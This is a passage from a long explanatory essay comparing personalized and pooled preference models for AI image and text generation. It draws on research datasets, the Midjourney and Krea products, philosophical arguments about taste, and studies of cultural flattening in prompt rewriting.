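where a larger γ pulls the new user harder toward the average. To see the effect, consider a vivid poster with color 3 and detail 1, and a muted etching with color 1 and detail 2.

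| | Color weight | Detail weight | Predicted chance of preferring the etching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user | 1 | 1 | 27% |
| New user, strong pull (γ = 0.5) | 0.24 | 1.35 | 70% |
| New user, weak pull (γ = 0.1) | −0.73 | 1.85 | 96% |

With either pull, three choices are enough to reverse the prediction. But with the strong pull, the model still predicts that this person prefers the more colorful of two equally detailed pictures, the opposite of their first choice. With the weak pull, the model gives its prediction for a new user a 96% probability after only three choices. Recommender researchers call this shortage of data on new users the cold-start problem. It gets worse with more features, and Bai and colleagues use 50.

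#### Other designs

P-RLHF, a 2024 method for language models, learns a vector for each user and feeds it into the reward model along with the text. The vector can affect the score in more complicated ways than a weighted sum, so the model could learn that someone likes bright posters but muted portraits. According to Dong and colleagues, the model is trained to predict choices both with the user's vector and with a generic vector that represents everybody. The system can use the generic vector for people it has no data on.

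PAL, another method from 2024, describes each person as a mixture of a few prototype tastes. With three prototypes, someone might be 70% the first, 20% the second and 10% the third. The shares add up to 100%, so PAL has to estimate only two numbers for a new user, and a few of that user's choices are enough for a rough estimate. But PAL can't represent a taste that is unlike any mixture of the prototypes.

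Methods based on reward features, including Bai and colleagues', give each user a weight for each feature, as in the example. They can represent unusual combinations of likes and dislikes but need more data than methods that use a handful of prototypes.

Other systems describe a user's taste in words. ViPer asks people to comment on a set of pictures, and a language model turns the comments into a list of likes and dislikes. PPD has a model that reads both images and text describe a user's preferences from four of their past choices. A user could read and correct such a profile, which is hard to do with 50 unlabeled numbers. But Bai and colleagues warn that these descriptions may be inaccurate when a user's history is very short, very long or varied.

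The most direct approach is to train a separate reward model for each person, which avoids assuming that their taste resembles anyone else's. But this needs by far the most data, because each model learns nothing from other users' data.

### PAMELA and taste in AI pictures

The most thorough data on individual taste in AI pictures comes from PAMELA, a dataset and model by Maerten and colleagues. They made 5,077 images (1,977 art and 3,100 photorealistic) with two recent generators, Flux 2 and Nano Banana. About 200 people rated them on a slider from "bad" to "excellent", giving roughly 70,000 ratings in total and 15 per image. Most earlier datasets had only a few ratings per picture or didn't record who gave them.

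Their model predicts how a given person will rate an image. It uses the image, the prompt, a description of the image's content and style, the person's demographic details and a learned vector for that person. The researchers trained it on their own ratings and on two older datasets of artworks and photographs.

A new user has no learned vector, so the system makes one from 15 pictures the user has rated. It finds the five training users whose liked pictures are most similar and blends their vectors, giving more weight to closer matches.

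The model was tested on 27 people who were new to it. It identified which of two pictures a person had rated higher 66.3% of the time, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, the best of the six pooled reward models tested. The other five scored between 51% and 60%.

#### Personalization or newer data?

Personalization may explain little of the two-point lead. PAMELA's training data came from the same generators and the same kind of raters as the test, an advantage HPSv3 didn't have. When the researchers removed the personal information and had the model predict average ratings, it still scored 68.0%, against 67.7% for HPSv3.

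They also retrained the model without some of its inputs. These accuracies are averages over all three datasets, so they are higher than the 66.3% for AI pictures alone:

| Version | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 73.1% | 70.6% |
| Without the person's vector | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| Without demographic details | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Without the description of the image | 73.3% | 68.7% |

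Removing the personal vector improved predictions for new users. Maerten and colleagues suggest that the model then relies more on demographic details, but removing those details instead lowered the score by only 0.3 points. Removing the image description, which contains nothing about the user, lowered it by 1.9 points, nearly as much as the model's whole lead over HPSv3.

The lead also depends on the settings. With only five rated pictures per new user, the system was no more accurate than HPSv3, scoring 63.7% or 64.1% depending on how many similar users it blended. Accuracy peaked with 15 pictures and fell to about 65% with 20 or 25, though more information about a person ought to help. The paper reports this comparison on the test users, so the best setting's score may be partly luck, and it gives no margin of error for the 27 people.

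Better evidence comes from pairs of pictures that people ranked in opposite orders. On these pairs, the model predicted 61.4% of individual preferences for known users and 55.2% for new ones. A pooled score ranks each pair the same way for everyone, so it can't do better than 50% if equal numbers of people favor each picture. The split may have been uneven for some pairs, which would let a pooled score do better, and the researchers don't report HPSv3's accuracy on the pairs people ranked differently. Still, the model seems to have learned real differences between people, especially those it had plenty of data on.

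Many of the model's errors come from pairs that a person rated almost equally. Excluding those pairs raised its accuracy to nearly 80%. HPSv3 improved almost as much, so the gain reflects noisy ratings more than personalization.

#### Choosing between pictures made for different people

To make pictures that people like, Maerten and colleagues used predicted ratings to steer the generator. They had a language model write 20 versions of a prompt, made a picture from each, and kept the one with the highest predicted rating. They repeated this for up to five rounds.

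People then compared pictures made for six of the users in the training data. The Bradley–Terry scores below are on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 27-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons.

| Pictures optimized for | Score |
|---|---|
| The participant's own taste | 1065 |
| Another participant's taste | 1038 |
| Nothing (the original prompt) | 1016 |
| HPSv3's pooled score | 959 |
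| Q-Align's pooled score | 922 |

People would choose pictures made for them with PAMELA over HPSv3's about 65% of the time, and pictures made for somebody else about 61% of the time. So most of PAMELA's advantage over HPSv3 remains when it uses the wrong person's taste. Matching the individual adds only about four percentage points, even for these users, whose tastes are well known.

PAMELA lacks a comparison with a pooled model trained on its own ratings. Researchers could test such a model on individuals and use it to optimize pictures in the same way, and any remaining gap would come from personalization.

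Optimizing for one person also narrowed the results, as the earlier mathematics predicts. In separate runs from the same starting prompt, the system kept arriving at the same elements for each user, such as weathered concrete and a mystical forest for one, or low camera angles and vivid colors for another. Maerten and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the model has found a stable taste, but someone who asked for ten pictures might get ten similar forests. Their examples vary between people and repeat for each person, although they didn't measure either effect.

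### Personal weights for 631 real users

Bai and colleagues found a much larger benefit from personalization. They used Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of people's choices between AI images generated from their own prompts. They studied the 631 users with the most comparisons and held back 50 comparisons from each for testing.

To find useful features, the researchers had a model label 50,000 images with about 512 visual attributes, such as art style, color palette and mood. They compressed these into 50 dimensions and trained a network to score any image on each one. Then they alternated between fitting each person's weights and adjusting the shared features to predict everyone's choices better.

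| Version | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Same weights for everyone, features fixed | 65.9% |
| Same weights for everyone, features adjusted | 69.5% |
| Personal weights, features fixed | 74.7% |
| Personal weights, features adjusted | 77.1% |

PAMELA lacks this comparison. Adjusting the features to the new data raised the pooled model's accuracy by about 3.7 points, and personal weights added another 7.6. Personalization also helped people with little data. When users were grouped by how many training comparisons they had, the gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 points in every group, including users with only 11 to 20.

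Each person's weights combine a shared average with an individual deviation, as in the two-feature example. Combining them this way improved accuracy by only about a point for users with 21 to 30 comparisons and made no difference for the group with the fewest comparisons.

These aren't quite new users, though, because their own training choices helped shape the shared features. The test may also be easier than PAMELA's, because Bai and colleagues describe holding back individual comparisons, not whole prompts, so the same prompt could appear in both training and testing. And since people wrote their own prompts, someone who always asks for anime characters may choose very consistently among them without revealing much about their taste in landscapes.

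Accurate predictions also don't guarantee that the weights describe someone's taste correctly. In a test with invented users, the method predicted about 90% of choices. But for one user, it gave the fifth feature a weight of 0.44 instead of the true 0.22, and the second feature 0 instead of 0.11. The features overlap, so different weights can produce nearly the same ranking. A company that showed people these weights as a description of their taste could mislead them.

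The researchers also used the personal scores to make pictures. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. The researchers left the model unchanged and adjusted the starting noise in 30 steps to raise the user's predicted score. The resulting pictures beat the ordinary ones in 63.0% of comparisons. Against the same ordinary pictures, PPD won 58.5% of comparisons, and adding a written profile to the prompt won 55.7%.

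GPT-5.5, not a person, made those judgments. It wrote a description of each user's taste from ten of their past choices, then decided which picture fit the description better. This shows that the pictures moved toward what a language model inferred about each user, which may differ from what the user would choose. The pictures did not consistently improve on four general measures of quality, so the gain doesn't seem to come from better pictures overall.

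### When people barely disagree

Results on text vary even more. Dong and colleagues tested eight ways of modeling preferences on three datasets, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They measured disagreement as the share of comparisons in which at least one user chose differently from the others.

| Dataset | Users | Comparisons with any disagreement | How often the majority matched each user |
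|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 real | 49% | 81–87% |

According to the abstract, performance differences between methods "could reach 36% when users strongly disagree". This is the gap between better and worse methods, not the improvement in predictions from personalization. P-RLHF was the most accurate on every dataset, by up to 6% over training a separate model for each person. Adding a user's three most relevant past choices to the prompt did little better than guessing.

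On the summaries, the only dataset with real people, nearly all the methods did about equally well, including the pooled one. The majority's preference already matched each person's more than 80% of the time, so there was little left to gain. The large improvements came on datasets with simulated users, and those in P-SOUPS have opposite preferences by design. Simulated users are also perfectly consistent, which makes their preferences easier to learn than real people's.

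In the simulations, pooling most hurts users who disagree with the majority. One user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, and the pooled model failed to capture this user's preferences. A model trained only on that user captured them well, while P-RLHF captured them only partly. A method can therefore have the best average accuracy and still serve people with unusual tastes worse than a simpler method does.

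Dong and colleagues tested ways to predict a new user's preferences from 30, 100 or 300 comparisons. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the pooled model, which may help explain PAMELA's small gain, since PAMELA also relies on similar users. Group preference optimization, which trains a model across many users to infer a person's preferences from a few examples, did far better. It performed almost as well as models trained on about 100,000 comparisons from one user. But Personal-LLM creates its users by blending a few existing reward models, so their tastes may be easier to infer than those of real people.

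#### The cost in safety

Personalization also made some reward models worse at judging safety and reasoning. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well in both areas and trained copies of it on individual users' choices. Performance in these areas on RewardBench, a standard test, fell by up to 20%. It dropped substantially with both sets of simulated users but stayed about the same with the summaries.

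The test measures whether a reward model favors safe and correct answers, so it doesn't show how much more harmful a chatbot's answers would become. The researchers also compared each personalized model with the original. Training the original on the same data with everyone's choices pooled might have damaged it too, because further training on a narrow task can make a model lose some of what it learned earlier. Personal weights on color and composition, like those in the image study, avoid this problem because they don't change the rest of the system.

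### Should personal preferences replace pooled ones?

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gârbacea (2026) argues that pooling people's preferences serves a hypothetical "average user" who represents no real person particularly well. In this view, a single score hides how much people differ, what each of them values and how their preferences depend on context. The paper draws on the mathematics of voting and on evidence that preferences vary between demographic groups.

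The claim about the average user holds for some tasks but not others. It fits the simulated user who usually disagreed with the majority, and it fits abstract art, where about three-quarters of taste is private. It fits the Reddit summaries badly, since each of the five annotators agreed with the majority's choice at least 81% of the time. Faces are in between, with more shared than private taste in Leder and colleagues' data.

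The results also give little reason to choose personal preferences instead of pooled ones. P-RLHF trains on a generic user alongside the individual ones, and Bai and colleagues start each person's weights from a shared average. When a new user has made few choices, any prediction of their taste has to rely on some resemblance to other people. A pooled score seems a sensible starting point, which the system can adjust as it collects evidence about the person.

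Gârbacea also answers the objection that personalization wouldn't work at scale. Someone's taste can be stored as 50 numbers, which take up almost no space, but using it can require a lot of computation. PAMELA's prompt search makes up to 100 pictures to deliver one, and adjusting the starting noise means running the whole generator 30 times. A company could reduce this computation by training the generator to take a user's vector as input, as PPD does, but would then have to retrain it whenever the system changed.

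The paper accepts that personalization has dangers, including filter bubbles, psychological manipulation and locking in people's current values. It proposes "bounded personalization", in which systems adapt to individuals but keep the same safety rules for everyone. The losses on RewardBench show why some boundary is necessary, at least when developers retrain a whole reward model for each user. A direct test would personalize a model's style while a separate, fixed model judged safety, then check whether people still benefited and whether safety scores stayed as high.

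## What two image-generation companies did

Gârbacea proposes that models learn personal preferences, and the image company Midjourney has offered a version of this since 2024. Krea, another image company, instead built a model around one strong taste, then one meant to cover a wide range of tastes.

Most of the evidence about these choices comes from the companies themselves. Developers see far more of a model's output than outsiders do, so their accounts are good evidence of which problems they noticed and how they responded. The accounts are weaker evidence that the solutions worked, because both companies sell access to their models and have little to gain from a neutral test. They also concern still images, so they may not apply to music or video.

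### Midjourney's personal profiles

Midjourney's *Personalization* help page gives the example prompt "a cat in a field of poppies", which leaves out the medium, lighting and mood, so the generator has to choose them. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney's new personalized image feature lets you generate images*, Midjourney says its algorithms used to fill such gaps with their own "preferences". These defaults generally reflected the combined preferences and biases of the Midjourney community.

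By June 2024, Midjourney was testing personalization as an alternative (Dataconomy, 2024). Users see two pictures at a time and choose the one they like better. Midjourney builds a profile from these choices and from pictures they "like" while browsing. If they add "--p" to a prompt, the generator tends to fill in details the prompt leaves out based on their tastes instead of the community's. A setting called stylize, from 0 to 1,000, controls how strongly the profile affects the picture.

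Midjourney's first version needed at least 200 ratings or likes. In a later update, *Profiles and Moodboards*, the company said that users could start with 40 ratings, that a profile should be fairly stable by 200, and that 2,000 would still improve it. "Stable" presumably means that more ratings don't change the profile much, but a stable profile could still describe the person's taste incorrectly.

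The update also let people keep several profiles and make "moodboards", which are styles based on pictures they upload. Someone who wants muted etchings for one project and glossy posters for another can use a separate profile or moodboard for each.

#### Do the profiles capture individual taste?

Some informal evidence comes from niji・journey, an anime image generator that Midjourney makes with the company Spellbrush. In niji・journey's *Introducing Personalization!* (2024), a developer describes having participants rank pairs of pictures, generating new pictures in each person's resulting style, and shuffling all the new pictures together. Participants always picked the ones in their own style as their favorites, including many that the developer thought were dubious.

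This result is much stronger than that of Maerten and colleagues, who gained about four percentage points by matching pictures to the right person. But the developer doesn't report how many people took part or how many pictures they saw, so it's hard to know how far to trust the result.

The developers also tested reliability by accident. They invited ten people to make about 10,000 ratings each, and three of the resulting styles were identical because two people hadn't shown up and the organizer had completed all three sets of ratings himself. With that many ratings, one person's profile came out the same each time and differed from everyone else's. This doesn't show how distinctive a profile is after 200 ratings.

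A profile can also mix style with subject matter. niji・journey warns that someone who rates only pictures of women will get a style that draws men badly. The developers noticed that the styles that drew especially handsome men all belonged to female users, and they suspect that people's ratings reflect which subjects they care about as well as how they like things drawn.

The writer Gwern made 5,445 ratings on Midjourney and found that personalization helped against the "Midjourney look", with its many colors and single centered figures, but that ratings beyond about 400 added very little. Gwern blames the choice of image pairs. A preference for a De Stijl painting over a photograph of a swimsuit model could mean that someone likes the painting's colors, dislikes photographs or is tired of swimsuits. Many choices were also easy to predict, so they provided little information. A choice that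 the system can predict with 95% confidence provides 0.29 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for a choice it considers a coin toss.

Gwern also had to resist upvoting glossy but unoriginal pictures, particularly after rating many. A personal profile would learn the habit of favoring such pictures too. Gwern suggests judging a model by the best picture in a batch instead of by how often its pictures win random comparisons. Suppose one model makes four pictures worth 7 points each and another makes pictures worth 3, 5, 6 and 10. The first has the higher average, but a user who keeps only the best picture does better with the second.

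#### From version 7 to version 8.2

Midjourney has made personalization more central over time. Version 7 turned it on by default, and users had to rate about 200 pictures before they could use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Midjourney’s V7 debuts with personalization and improved image quality*. If users had to turn personalization on themselves, mostly enthusiasts would do so, and people who never change settings would keep getting the shared default style.

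Midjourney then released an early version 8 on March 17, 2026, according to Crosley's *Midjourney V8 Prompting* (2026). In its *V8 Alpha* announcement, the company said it was still working on the model's default look and urged users to rely on personalization, even at maximum strength. Crosley argues that creative control has shifted from the prompt to the profile.

Midjourney made version 8.1 the default in June and has since released version 8.2. In *Version 8.2*, the company says the new model understands personal taste much better, especially for people with many ratings, but it gives no figures. *Personalization and Web Updates* introduced a way to build a profile by scrolling through pictures and clicking on some, which the company expects to be faster and more accurate than comparing pairs. The feature is still in the help pages, and *Using the Website* confirms that a general profile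 from version 7 works with version 8.2.

Midjourney still uses pooled preferences, though. It asked the whole community to rate pictures before releasing version 8 and thanked users for the ratings that made version 8.2 possible. Personal profiles adjust a model that the community's ratings have already helped to shape.

#### Sharing a taste

Each profile has a short code that other people can add to a prompt to get pictures in the owner's style. People can also blend several profiles on niji・journey, according to its *Introducing personalization on mobile!* (2025).

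A personal taste can therefore become a group's style. If ten illustrators at a studio use the art director's code, their pictures will probably look more like each other's and less like other studios'. That is useful for a comic book that needs one look. But if a few codes became popular across the site, personalization could produce a handful of shared styles instead of one for each user. The niji・journey developer wonders whether sharing will make tastes converge, or make them diverge faster because people are sharing stranger tastes.

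Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of how much Midjourney's pictures vary across users, with and without profiles. Outsiders could begin one by running the same prompts with many people's codes. The closest available evidence is in *Visual Personalization Turing Test* (Abdal, 2026), which uses neither company's product. Across four prompts, pictures for the same profile were very consistent, and pictures for different profiles were less alike. Personalization would be expected to produce this pattern, but four prompts are too few to show how large the effect is.

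### Krea's first model and the "AI look"

Breunig describes the "AI look" as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too many blurred backgrounds. Krea tried to avoid this look with FLUX.1 Krea, which it released with Black Forest Labs on July 31, 2025 (The Decoder, *BFL and Krea release FLUX.1 Krea*).

In a post that Breunig quotes, Krea traces part of the problem to aesthetic scorers, models that predict how attractive people would find a picture. Developers commonly use one called LAION Aesthetics to select training images. Krea found that it strongly favors pictures of women, blurry backgrounds, overly soft textures and bright images.

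Even a moderate bias can have a large effect. Suppose 30% of the pictures in a collection have blurred backgrounds, and a filter keeps 80% of those but only 40% of the others. Pictures with blurred backgrounds then make up 46% of what remains. If the developer later picks a smaller set for fine-tuning, and again selects them at twice the rate of the others, their share rises to 63%.

If a scorer trained on many people's ratings selects the pretraining images, the base model can learn their pooled preferences before any preference tuning. This makes pooled preferences harder to distinguish from tendencies learned in pretraining.

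Krea's other explanation is the tuning itself. The company thinks data from many people helps with anatomy, lettering and following the prompt, which have right answers. For aesthetics, it calls mixing different tastes "almost adversarial", because the result is a compromise that pleases nobody. But in the three-picture example, mixing tastes could also produce the majority's favorite.

Krea therefore chose one taste and tuned the model toward it. According to ScriptByAI's *Free AI Image Generator That Actually Makes Images Look Human*, Krea first fine-tuned the model on fewer than a million selected images, then on comparisons by raters who understood the project's intended look. Krea still merged several people's judgments into one score, but these people shared an aim, so less disagreement was lost.

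Black Forest Labs says the model offers "diverse, visually interesting images", while ScriptByAI says Krea deliberately narrowed its output to one aesthetic. Both could be true if the model's images look different from other models' images but similar to each other. Black Forest Labs also reports that people preferred the model to earlier open models, which shows that its aesthetic was popular but doesn't measure how varied its images are.

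Breunig informally compared Krea's model with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. He had the language model Claude describe three photographs, then gave each description to both image models. For a picture of a cat on a cabinet, GPT-4.1 followed the description more closely, but Breunig liked Krea's version better. In a portrait, GPT-4.1 produced the shiny skin and blurred background that Krea had avoided. These are one person's opinions of single pictures, so they can't show how much a model's pictures vary.

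The prompts were also very detailed. Breunig had tried vague ones, such as a request for a portrait of a beautiful person, but dropped them because the models produced different subjects and contexts. Using only detailed prompts makes styles easier to compare but leaves out short prompts, where a model's default matters most.

Krea has since retired FLUX.1 Krea from its own service, but Black Forest Labs published the weights, and people who downloaded them can still run the model. A market of many models with distinct aesthetics gives users a lasting choice only if the models they like stay available.

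### Krea 2 and the reward for variety

Krea introduced Krea 2 on May 12, 2026, complaining that most image models return something "polished, safe, and nice" (Krea, 2026). The model's technical report describes how Krea tried to preserve many styles at several stages of training.

Krea began with the pretraining data. It used aesthetic scores only to remove extremely poor pictures, because a scorer may reject motion blur that an artist wanted. It also sorted images into clusters and sampled them to keep rare kinds of picture. It trained classifiers to filter out AI-made images after finding that even a small proportion biased the model's output, which Krea attributes to these images being easier to learn. Filtering them out should also keep a new model from reproducing older models' tendencies.

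The later stages are more conventional. Krea fine-tuned Krea 2 on a small set of highly aesthetic images and then on comparisons. People who knew the model well made the human judgments in-house. In the final stage, the main reward is a Bradley–Terry model of general aesthetic appeal. So Krea still pools its raters' preferences and tries to add variety in other ways.

A prompt expander is a language model that turns a short request into the kind of detailed description the image model was trained on. It fills in details the user left out, as a Midjourney profile does, but without any information about the user's taste.

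To train the expander, Krea has it write a group of descriptions for one request, then makes a picture from each and scores the results. Krea found that expanders can settle on one safe style that scores well. To prevent this, it added a reward for differences among the pictures in a group, measured with DINOv3, an image embedding model. When Krea lowered this reward during training, the pictures quickly became less varied once the reward was too small, so Krea kept it active throughout.

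A small example shows how a reward for variety can be too weak to do anything. Suppose a safe style earns 8 points for quality and an unusual one earns 7. Let p be the share of pictures in the unusual style, and let the variety score be the chance that two random pictures have different styles. The expected total is

8 − p + w × 2p(1 − p)

where w is the weight on variety. The best p is 1/2 − 1/(4w), or zero if that is negative. With a weight of 2, the unusual style makes up 37.5% of the pictures, and with a weight of 1 it makes up 25%. At 0.5 or below, it disappears completely, even though it is almost as good as the safe style.

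Krea describes its experiment as brief and gives no measurements. Still, the result supports the view that maximizing a score is enough to narrow output, because Krea changed the weight on variety without changing whose preferences it was scoring.

The reward applies to pictures made from the same request, so it mainly widens the range each person sees, as a diverse default does. DINOv3 may also count a change of subject or layout as variety, so a high score doesn't guarantee many styles.

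To get a particular style, users can give Krea 2 one or more reference pictures, set how strongly each affects the result, and mix them. Krea says a common failure during development was copying the reference picture's subject along with its style. References work well for people who have an example of what they want. A Midjourney profile may suit people who know what they like when they see it but can't describe it or find an example.

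### Variety and consistency

Midjourney's anime generator has also moved toward a more varied default. niji・journey's *Welcome to Niji 8!* (2026), published on November 24, describes the new model as combining Niji 7's aesthetics with Niji 6's variety. Niji 7 kept a character the same when the user repeated a prompt, while Niji 8 offers many different versions.

The developers knew that some users would dislike this, and one of them was dismayed when a familiar prompt no longer produced the same girl. People want a range of options until they've decided on a character, and consistency after that. Niji 8 treats prompt length as a sign of how much the user has decided, so longer prompts produce less varied pictures. That helps, but a short prompt can come from someone who knows exactly which character they want.

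The developers therefore delayed the launch until users could keep a character consistent by editing an existing picture. Krea's newest model, Krea 3, is also for editing. Customers can train it on a particular product, person or style. *Krea launched Krea 3 for fast and precise image editing* (gen-ai.news, 2026) describes this training as practical for work that needs consistent results across many images.

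## The harms of filter bubbles and of cultural flattening

Midjourney and Krea judge their models largely by which pictures people prefer, but some harms wouldn't show up in those choices. Someone's taste can stop developing even though they enjoy every picture they get, and a small tradition can lose its audience while a default look pleases most people. Some of the arguments about these harms are much older than generative models, so working out which kind of model they support takes some care.

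### Hume's qualified judges

The classic argument for a common standard comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Applied to generative models, it runs as follows:

1. Some judgments of art are better than others.
2. The best judges have good sense, fine perception, practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice.
3. What these judges agree on is the true standard of beauty.
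4. A model should therefore aim at that standard, even if a user currently prefers something else.

Hume argues only for the first three steps. He points out that anyone who ranked the poet John Ogilby with Milton would seem absurd. To show that perception can be better or worse, he retells a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from the same barrel, and one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at both until they empty the barrel and find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom.

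One objection is that we can't tell who the good judges are. Hume replies that this is a question of fact, which people can settle with evidence and argument. Time is also a test of quality, and people have admired Homer for two thousand years. But we can't use this test on a style that appeared six months ago, and critics can mistake their own prejudices for standards. Hume's rules require a critic to take the point of view of a work's intended audience, yet he calls the Quran a "wild and absurd performance".

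Even if the argument works, it doesn't support averaging raters' judgments. Hume thinks most people lack at least one of the five qualities, and in the wine story the two men who were right would have lost a vote. He also warns that some showy kinds of beauty please at first but soon grow tiresome. Raters who choose between two pictures at a glance risk favoring that kind of beauty. Krea's in-house raters, who know its model well, are closer to the critics Hume had in mind than a large crowd is, but practice is only one of his requirements.

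Hume also allows for much variation in personal taste. He thinks a reader might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and he doesn't fault preferences that come from age or temperament. A system built on his view might use critics to screen out poor work, then match the rest to each person.

Psychologists have measured private taste, but it's unclear how much of it Hume would consider blameless. He could say that people disagree about abstract art partly because few of them have looked at much of it. If that's right, viewers should agree more as they gain experience.

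### Common experiences and unplanned encounters

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives a different reason to limit personalization in *#Republic* (2017), a book about the internet and democracy:

1. People in a diverse society need some common experiences, which give them things to talk about and help them see each other as fellow citizens.
2. They also need to come across topics and views that they wouldn't have chosen in advance.
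3. If everyone filters what they see to suit themselves, they get less of both.
4. So people shouldn't filter everything.

Spotify's podcast experiment fits the third premise. Personalization made listeners slightly less alike in what they played and narrowed the range each one heard. Less evidence shows that such filtering damages public life, since Liu and colleagues' short experiments with partisan videos found no detectable effect on attitudes.

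Sunstein's argument is mostly about news and politics, but a film or song can also be a common experience. In the three-picture example, the bonus for seeing the same picture as other people represented the benefit of sharing an experience.

A model tuned on pooled preferences doesn't provide much of that bonus, though, because it gives people similar works rather than the same one. Two people who each get a story about Elias the lighthouse keeper can't argue about the ending, because each story has its own. A film they had both seen would give them more in common, even if they disagreed about it. The pooled default also provides few unplanned encounters, since it keeps returning the look that raters liked most. Sunstein's argument better fits a museum or a public broadcaster, which can show many people the same unfamiliar work.

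### Whether a fitted system stops taste developing

Suppose Hume is right that taste improves through practice and comparison. If a system mostly shows people what they already like, they get little practice with anything else and have little to compare their favorites with. Their taste will develop more slowly than it would with a more varied selection.

Freese (2026), in *The Opposite of Personalization*, makes a similar case for things that nobody selected for us, such as a strange book shelved beside the one we wanted or a band playing in a bar we happened to enter. Freese worries that very little would change us in a world where everything was perfectly personalized.

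One reply is that liking something can lead people to unfamiliar work. The philosopher Alexander Nehamas argues in *An Essay on Beauty and Judgment* that the better we know a work we love, the more other works we need to know to see what makes it different. Some of those turn out to be beautiful too, and they lead us to still more works. Someone who loves manga might discover Japanese woodblock prints this way.

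A personalized system could help someone's taste develop by suggesting works just outside it. That depends on what the developer rewards, because scoring the system only on whether the person likes the next picture discourages suggestions they might dislike. A shared default is no better for someone's development, because it gives everyone practice with a single look. So this argument also favors variety over an average of raters' preferences.

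### A world where everyone likes the same things

In *A Promise of Happiness*, his Tanner Lectures of 2001, Nehamas argues that universal agreement about beauty would be a nightmare even if everyone had excellent taste:

1. What people find beautiful shapes their lives and characters.
2. Having a style of one's own requires being different from other people.
3. If everyone loved the same things for the same reasons, nobody would have a style of their own.
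4. Such a world would be "desolate", however good the things were.

Nehamas thinks a world in which everyone liked Shakespeare or Bach for the same reasons would be no better than one in which everyone watched *Baywatch*.

Supporters of a shared default can reply that they aren't proposing anything like this. People who get the same kind of picture from an image generator can still dislike the pictures and love different films. That seems right, so the argument's strength depends on how much of what people read, watch and look at is generated. It would be much stronger if most of the stories people read came from a few models.

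The argument doesn't support complete personalization either. Nehamas thinks that finding something beautiful includes hoping that other people will love it too. Beautiful things create many partial communities instead of a single universal one. A picture that a machine makes for one person, and that nobody else ever sees, can't create a community.

He also says that people who let a critic or a celebrity choose their preferences don't have a taste of their own. A system that learns from someone's choices differs in that it starts with that person's preferences, but it still makes some choices for them. The styles he admires most can surprise us, whereas PAMELA kept returning to the same mystical forest for one of its users.

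His view therefore seems closest to favoring many groups with different tastes. Several opinionated models could provide that, and so could Midjourney's shareable style codes, as long as no single code became everyone's favorite.

### What a majority default does to smaller traditions

Another argument against a shared default concerns people whose traditions are in the minority:

1. When a request leaves something open, a model fills the gap with what is common in its training data or popular with its raters.
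2. Large and wealthy groups supply most of the data and most of the ratings.
3. Smaller traditions will therefore appear rarely or in a simplified form.
4. This harms the people who belong to them, even if most users are satisfied.

*On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) describes work by Qadri and colleagues that names the two outcomes in the third step: omission, where a culture doesn't appear at all, and simplification, where it appears in only one dimension.

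People who leave details unspecified often notice what the model leaves out. In *Fabula* (2026), a study of writers using an AI storytelling tool, one writer deliberately gave no clues about the characters and got white, middle-class people. Another used gender-neutral terms for a character and kept getting a white man in his forties.

*Exposing Blindspots* (2025) measured this default in five open image models, using prompts for six countries and prompts that named no country. The pictures from prompts without a country were most like the American ones, with a similarity of 0.892, where 1 means the same mix of pictures. The models also merged two distinct cultures, as their pictures of China and Korea were almost as similar to each other, at 0.888.

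#### Naming the country

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) shows why users who want something else may not get it just by asking. Many commercial image generators first have a language model rewrite the user's request, as Krea's prompt expander does. Users usually can't switch this off, and on the generators' ordinary websites they can't see the rewritten version.

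The researchers wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room". They submitted each one in English without naming a country, and then for 31 combinations of language and place, such as Italy in Italian. They collected the rewritten prompts from OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and from Google's Imagen 4.

They first measured how far each rewritten prompt was from the version with no country, using 1 minus their cosine similarity. The United States was closest in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, and Finland reached 0.47 in one of them. This distance isn't a fault in itself, because a Finnish living room ought to look somewhat different from the default.

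The vocabulary is a clearer problem. For each place, the researchers picked out the ten added words most distinctive of it and counted how many of the 280 prompts got at least one. In the Swiss and Nordic contexts that scored worst, 77% to 96% of prompts did. The rewriting put snow and chalets into requests about advertising, politics and family life. It added pyramids and sphinxes to prompts for Egypt, and sombreros and cactuses to prompts for Mexico.

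Urman and colleagues tested whether the rewriting affects the pictures by giving original and rewritten prompts to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts themselves. Kangaroos became typical in pictures of Australia only with the rewritten prompts. For India, the models added some stereotypes, such as bindis, even with the original prompts. This direct test covered four English-speaking countries, with a smaller check on Switzerland, so it's less certain how much the rewriting matters elsewhere.

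These results complicate the claim that models flatten non-Western cultures in particular, because Switzerland and the Nordic countries, which are rich and Western, came out worst on this measure. But image quality does seem to be lower for non-Western cultures. *Culture in Action* (2025) found that image models showed social activities less accurately and with less variety for countries in the Global South. Qwen-Image, for example, scored 0.55 for faithfulness there and 0.60 for the Global North.

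Correcting a picture afterward may not help much. *Exposing Blindspots* reports that when models were told five times in a row to make a picture represent a country, people from that country rated the results worse and worse. A standard automatic score for how well the picture matched the prompt stayed flat or rose slightly, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the decline.

#### Writing in India and the United States

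In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) tested whether AI also changes what people write. They recruited 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. Each person wrote short texts about a favorite food, a festival or holiday, and a public figure, plus a short request for time off work. The researchers gave 65 participants, chosen at random, autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, which often proposed pizza as the food and Christmas as the festival.

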